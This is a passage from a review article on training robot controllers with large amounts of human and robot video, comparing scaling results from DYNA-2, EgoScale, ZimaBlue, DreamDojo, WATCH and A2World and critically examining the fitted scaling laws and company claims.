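Ye and colleagues traced most of DreamZero's failures to the generated video rather than to the commands. The robot usually did what the video showed, even when the video showed a mistake. Majumdar observed that objects in generated video duplicate, vanish or change shape, which is a practical problem for a controller that follows the video. If a second cup appears in the prediction, the robot may reach for a cup that isn't there. The five-billion-parameter DreamZero was more prone to these visual errors than the larger one, and they led to wrong movements.

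A less obvious error is to predict the robot's movements correctly but not what happens to the object. In one WorldOracle episode, a robot hangs up a yellow towel and then a pink one. GE-Sim 2.0, a robot simulator built on a video model, moved the arms correctly but left the yellow towel on the table. Dianjing showed both towels hanging. Anyone using GE-Sim to test a controller on this task would have counted a success as a failure.

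Drift matters more for these simulators than for DreamZero because they have to continue from their own output, while DreamZero gets real camera frames after every chunk. Dianjing's score fell from 73.5 on ordinary AgiBot episodes to 56.4 on long ones, and from 70.7 to 54.8 on YAM, as small errors in object positions accumulated from clip to clip. Passing on compressed frames instead of finished pictures reduced the problem, but Wang and colleagues think solving it will probably take a memory that covers the whole episode.

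## Robot performance as video data grows

If training on more video helps robots as training on more text helped language models, robots should improve steadily as their controllers train on more video. Several groups tested this in 2026 by training versions of one model on increasing amounts of video. The robots improved, sometimes by a lot, but almost all the footage showed people or robots handling objects, and in most of the studies it came with some record of how the hands or arms moved.

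### From a thousand hours to a million

The largest test so far involves DYNA-2, a world-action model that Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August. The company pretrained it on over a million hours of first-person human video, with no footage of robots. The videos show people cooking, tidying, folding and assembling things, according to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* in the newsletter topicqueue.

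The website gmagazine carries a detailed summary of the company's technical report. Dyna trained versions of the model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours. Each set contained all the smaller ones and had the same proportion of footage from each source, so the sets differed in size but not in kind. The company then measured three things:

- how well each version predicted people's movements in 100 hours of new video
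- how well it predicted robots' movements on 39 tasks, before any training on robots
- how well it controlled real robots on 14 tasks, after training on at most ten hours of robot data for each

| Hours of human video | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on people's movements | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.054 |
| Error on robots' movements | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.124 | 0.117 |
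| Average score, 14 robot tasks | 20% | 28% | 45% | 53% |
| Turning the key in a lockbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Untwisting a bottle cap | 10% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Fetching a drink | 58% | 75% | 83% | 83% |

Dyna fitted a power law to the error on people's movements, with D as the number of hours:

error = 0.0691 · D^−0.0184

With a thousand times as much video, the error falls by only 12% (1000^−0.0184 = 0.88). Over the same range, the robots' average score rose from 20% to 53%.

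### How a small fall in error can double the score

Like the loss on images and video, the error in predicting people's movements probably has a floor, since nobody can be sure whether someone at a kitchen counter will reach for the knife or the bread. If the floor were 0.050 (an invented figure), the part of the error that training can remove would fall from 0.012 to 0.004, or by two thirds.

Mistakes also compound over a long task, as in the shell game. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the chance of failing at each step falls by the same two thirds, from 8% to 2.7%. The chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 19% (0.92²⁰) to 58% (0.973²⁰). If the chance of failing at each step fell by only 12%, as the total error did, the chance of completing the task would rise from 19% to 23%.

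Other measurements fit this explanation. The share of predictions within a strict margin of the true movement rose by about half, though only to 2.6%. The error on robots' movements fell by 35%, nearly three times as much as the error on people's. Both the error on robots' movements and the robots' average score improved most between 10,000 and 100,000 hours of video. The error on people's movements hardly changed over that step, so it is a poor guide to how well the robots will do.

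### The lockbox

The robot never turned the key after pretraining on 100,000 hours of video or less, but turned it 90% of the time after a million. A key has to be lined up precisely before it will turn, so a robot could get steadily more accurate for a long time without its score changing. The task may also depend on rare footage, and if the share of clips showing keys stayed the same, the largest set had ten times as many of them as the one before it. Or one training run may have been unusually good or bad. A single jump can't show which explanation is right, but it makes forecasts for individual tasks look unreliable, because nobody could have predicted it from the scores of zero on the smaller sets.

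The lockbox also accounts for most of the last improvement in the average. If all 14 tasks have equal weight, going from 0% to 90% on the lockbox adds 6.4 points to the average, which rose by only 8. The average for the other 13 tasks went from about 22% to 30%, then 48%, then 50%. Most of the gain on those tasks came in the first 100,000 hours, and the next 900,000 added only about two points.

This is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that performance improves "smoothly and predictably" with every added hour, "without hitting plateaus". The measured errors also fall less smoothly than the fitted laws predict. For robots' movements, the law predicts that error falls by 15% with each tenfold increase in video, but the actual falls were 3%, 29% and 6%. A power law has two adjustable constants, so it will fit four falling points fairly well even if the true curve has a different shape.

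As the newsletter topicqueue points out, Dyna designed, ran and scored the tests itself, and has released neither the model nor the data. Outsiders could repeat part of the evaluation on their own models, since 27 of the 39 prediction tasks come from a public dataset. Topicqueue also notes that the most widely reported result, a rise from 20% to between 80% and 90%, comes from a single manufacturing task.

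### Hand movements without video prediction

Six months earlier, Nvidia researchers had found a similar trend with a model that doesn't predict video. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA on 20,854 hours of first-person human video. Software tracked the wearer's hands and converted their positions into wrist movements and joint angles for a robot hand. The model learned to predict these movements from an image and an instruction, so all of its video had action labels, though most were noisy.

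The researchers compared versions trained on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. They then trained each version on robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, including sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. Average task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71 out of 1, with no sign of levelling off. The error on new human video closely followed this formula:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln D

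Zheng and colleagues define D as the number of hours, but their formula would then give a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, and the error then falls from 0.024 to 0.015. Even so, the error would reach zero at about three million hours, so the formula must stop holding before that point.

The labels had to include finger movements as well as wrist movements. When the model learned only wrist movements, it did poorly on all the tasks, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. Performance therefore depends on more than the hours of video, because a robot can learn much more or much less from the same footage depending on what the model has to predict.

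### Video without action labels

ZimaBlue is the clearest evidence that unlabelled video can improve a robot's performance. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZimaBlue*, from a research group at the Chinese retailer JD, started with the five-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 and trained it in three stages:

1. The model learned to predict future frames in up to 120,000 hours of video, with no action labels.
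2. It learned to predict frames and commands together from 6,000 hours of recordings of several kinds of robot.
3. It trained on DROID's recordings of the Franka arm, which was also the arm in the tests.

The researchers compared versions that skipped some of this training. They tested each on 12 tasks without giving it demonstrations of them. Four of the tasks had disturbances such as flashing lights, an unfamiliar tablecloth or extra objects.

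| Training before DROID | 8 standard tasks | 4 disturbed tasks | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original video generator only | 46.7% | 15.0% | 36.1% |
| With 6,000 hours of robot data | 57.9% | 22.5% | 46.1% |
| With robot data and 60,000 hours of video | 82.9% | 35.0% | 66.9% |
| With robot data and 120,000 hours of video | 87.9% | 57.5% | 77.8% |

Ten points of the overall improvement came from labelled robot data, and the other 31.7 came from video. The gain from the first 60,000 hours of video is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain from the next 60,000 is less certain, because the robot attempted each task only ten times. The video included recordings of robots as well as people. The robot recordings, some of them from DROID itself, had the commands left out.

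The final system has a small, fast network that adjusts the robot's movements between the large model's predictions. Without it, the version trained on all the video succeeded 63.9% of the time instead of 77.8%. Reacting faster therefore improved the success rate about as much as training on all the video instead of half.

### Does predicting video help?

Dyna's most useful experiment on this question kept labelled human video at 50,000 hours and added unlabelled video. The error in predicting robots' movements fell from 0.340 with no added video to 0.245 with 1,000 hours, 0.170 with 10,000 and 0.120 with 50,000, while the error for people's movements rose slightly. So learning to predict video helped the model apply what it had learned from people to robots.

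Adding unlabelled video helped much less when the model had more labels. With 250,000 hours of labelled video, adding 750,000 unlabelled hours lowered the prediction error on robots only from 0.10 to 0.084. Prediction error doesn't measure how many more tasks a robot would complete.

The press release misleadingly describes DYNA-2 as training on "pure video instead of scarce action data". Pretraining used no robot data, but according to topicqueue, the annotation included 3D hand tracking and action labels derived from wrist positions and grasps.

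In *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026), Park, Kim and colleagues at Naver AI Lab compared several ways of training on the same human footage. Their method, WATCH, pairs clips of similar movements from the same task, such as two people washing dishes in different kitchens. The model receives the video and hand movements from one clip, plus the first frame of the other, and predicts the movements and remaining frames of the second clip. Copying the look of the first kitchen doesn't help, so the model has to use the movement.

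They tested the method on a simulated humanoid that follows human demonstrations:

| Pretraining on human video | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 40.9% |
| Clips of the same task, paired at random | 38.8% |
| Ordinary prediction within each clip | 51.2% |
| WATCH | 68.3% |

The same footage changed robot performance by 0 to 27 points, depending on the training method. Many researchers gain less than 27 points by collecting ten times as much data.

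Park and colleagues also separated the effects of predicting video and predicting hand movements. Predicting hand movements alone helped more on the humanoid, which used the same movement format as the pretraining data, while predicting video alone helped more on a two-armed robot that used a different format. The two-armed robot's success rate was 59.6% with no pretraining on human video, 64.6% with video prediction alone and 65.4% with both. This agrees with Dyna's finding that video prediction is most useful for transfer between different bodies.

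### Do action labels help?

In *Learning Transferable Dynamics Priors from Action to World Modeling*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the value of labels using only recordings of robots. They trained their model, A2World, on about 2.2 million recordings from more than 20 kinds of robot. One version learned to predict future camera footage from a given set of commands, and another from a written instruction. They then turned both versions into controllers and tested them on simulated tasks with changes to the lighting, camera position and other conditions.

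The version that learned from commands succeeded 88.5% of the time, and the one that learned from instructions succeeded 85.8% of the time. A controller that started from a general video generator, without training on robot footage, succeeded 80.2% of the time. Training on robot footage therefore added 5.6 percentage points even without action labels, and the labels added another 2.7.

Huang and colleagues argue that commands are better because they leave less to guess. A robot can carry out "pick up the cup" in many ways, but a given set of commands has more or less one result. The detailed scores only partly support this explanation. The version trained with commands did much better on images with added noise (80.9% versus 60.7%) and somewhat better on reworded instructions (100% versus 93.3%). On the other five kinds of change, the two versions scored within two points of each other. If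 training with commands had mainly taught the model physics, the benefit would probably be more widespread.

A network can also infer labels from the video itself. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, another Nvidia study, used this method on 44,711 hours of human video:

1. An encoder reads two consecutive frames and summarises the change between them in a short list of numbers.
2. A decoder tries to rebuild the later frame from the earlier one and this list.
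3. Because the list is short, it has room only for the most important changes, which in first-person video are mostly the person's own movements.
4. The main model learns to predict video with these lists as stand-ins for commands, then trains on a robot's real commands.

DreamDojo also tested training the model to predict frames without such labels. The model learned something about how unfamiliar objects behave, but was later less responsive to a robot's commands. DreamDojo reports that more data, and more varied data, improved the model on every benchmark. The model is a simulator, so these results measure how well it predicts the effect of a command, not how often a robot completes a task.

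Models still seem to learn more from large amounts of labelled data than from similar amounts of unlabelled video. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, ZimaBlue succeeded 49.5% of the time, compared with 57.4% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a VLA trained on 100,000 hours of recordings with actions. On the hardest part, unfamiliar tasks with several steps, ZimaBlue scored 16.5% and the Xiaomi model 32.1%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

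| System | Footage | Action labels in pretraining | Predicts video |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA-2 | 1 million hours of people | Hand positions and grasps | Yes |
| EgoScale | 20,854 hours of people | Wrist and finger movements | No |
| ZimaBlue | 120,000 hours of people and robots | None on this video, but commands on 6,000 hours of robot data | Yes |
| DreamDojo | 44,711 hours of people | Inferred from the frames | Yes |
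| WATCH | 10,000 hours of paired clips of people | Hand movements | Yes |
| A2World | 2.2 million recordings of robots | Robot commands | Yes |

EgoScale shows that more human video can improve a robot's performance even if its model doesn't predict any of that video, and ZimaBlue shows that video without action labels can also help. So neither video prediction nor action labels are essential, although each helped in at least one controlled comparison.

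### Does the footage have to resemble the task?

All six systems trained on footage of hands or grippers manipulating objects, mostly at close range, and the tests also required the robots to manipulate objects. None of the experiments compared this footage with an equal number of hours of other video, such as football matches or traffic, so they don't show how much of the improvement depends on the footage resembling the test tasks.

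ZimaBlue offers some indirect evidence that the kind of video matters. The version that succeeded only 36.1% of the time started from a generator that had already learned from a large general collection of video, and more relevant footage then helped a great deal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, arguing that video generators designed for making digital content are "inherently inadequate" for physical environments. That seems too strong, since ZimaBlue began as such a generator. But it is quite possible that another 120,000 hours of general video would have helped much less than the relevant footage did.

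The studies also share some of their footage. EgoScale and DreamDojo list the same numbers of scenes, tasks and objects, so they probably used largely the same collection, and ZimaBlue's training data included DreamDojo's. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each group had collected its own footage.

### What the curves mean for the rival views

These curves show the effect of adding video of purposeful human activity, usually filmed from the point of view of the person doing it, rather than video in general.

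This fits Levine's view that video should help most when people's movements reveal some of their thinking. But first-person video of someone cooking is both purposeful and visually similar to what a kitchen robot sees, so the benefit could come from either. Researchers could separate the two by comparing video of skilled work shot from across the room with first-person video of someone moving objects at random. If purpose matters more, the video of skilled work should help more, even though it looks less like what the robot sees.

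DYNA-2 and ZimaBlue both improved when they learned to predict more unlabelled video, much as language models improved with more text. This also gives some support to the view that one training method works for every kind of data. But the similarity is limited because GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a prompt, while DYNA-2 needed robot demonstrations of each of the 14 tasks. Its developers also had to choose suitable footage and track people's hands.

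The results are mixed evidence for LeCun's view. Both models learned useful things by generating video, which he advises against, but neither robot has to wait for a finished video before it moves. DYNA-2 doesn't use predicted frames when it controls a robot, and ZimaBlue's fast network uses the large model's internal features. The training may therefore be useful because of the representation it produces rather than the pictures. Training a JEPA on the same footage would directly test whether generating the pictures was necessary, but none of these studies did so.

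If only purposeful first-person video gives these gains, developers have much less of it than the size of YouTube suggests, and someone has to record more. That is still faster than recording demonstrations with a remotely operated robot, by about five times in one study that Park and colleagues cite and ten times in another. Dyna Robotics says it has a clear path to ten million hours of video, or about 1,700 years of one person's waking life. According to the scaling law the company fitted, that would lower the error on robots' movements by another 15%.
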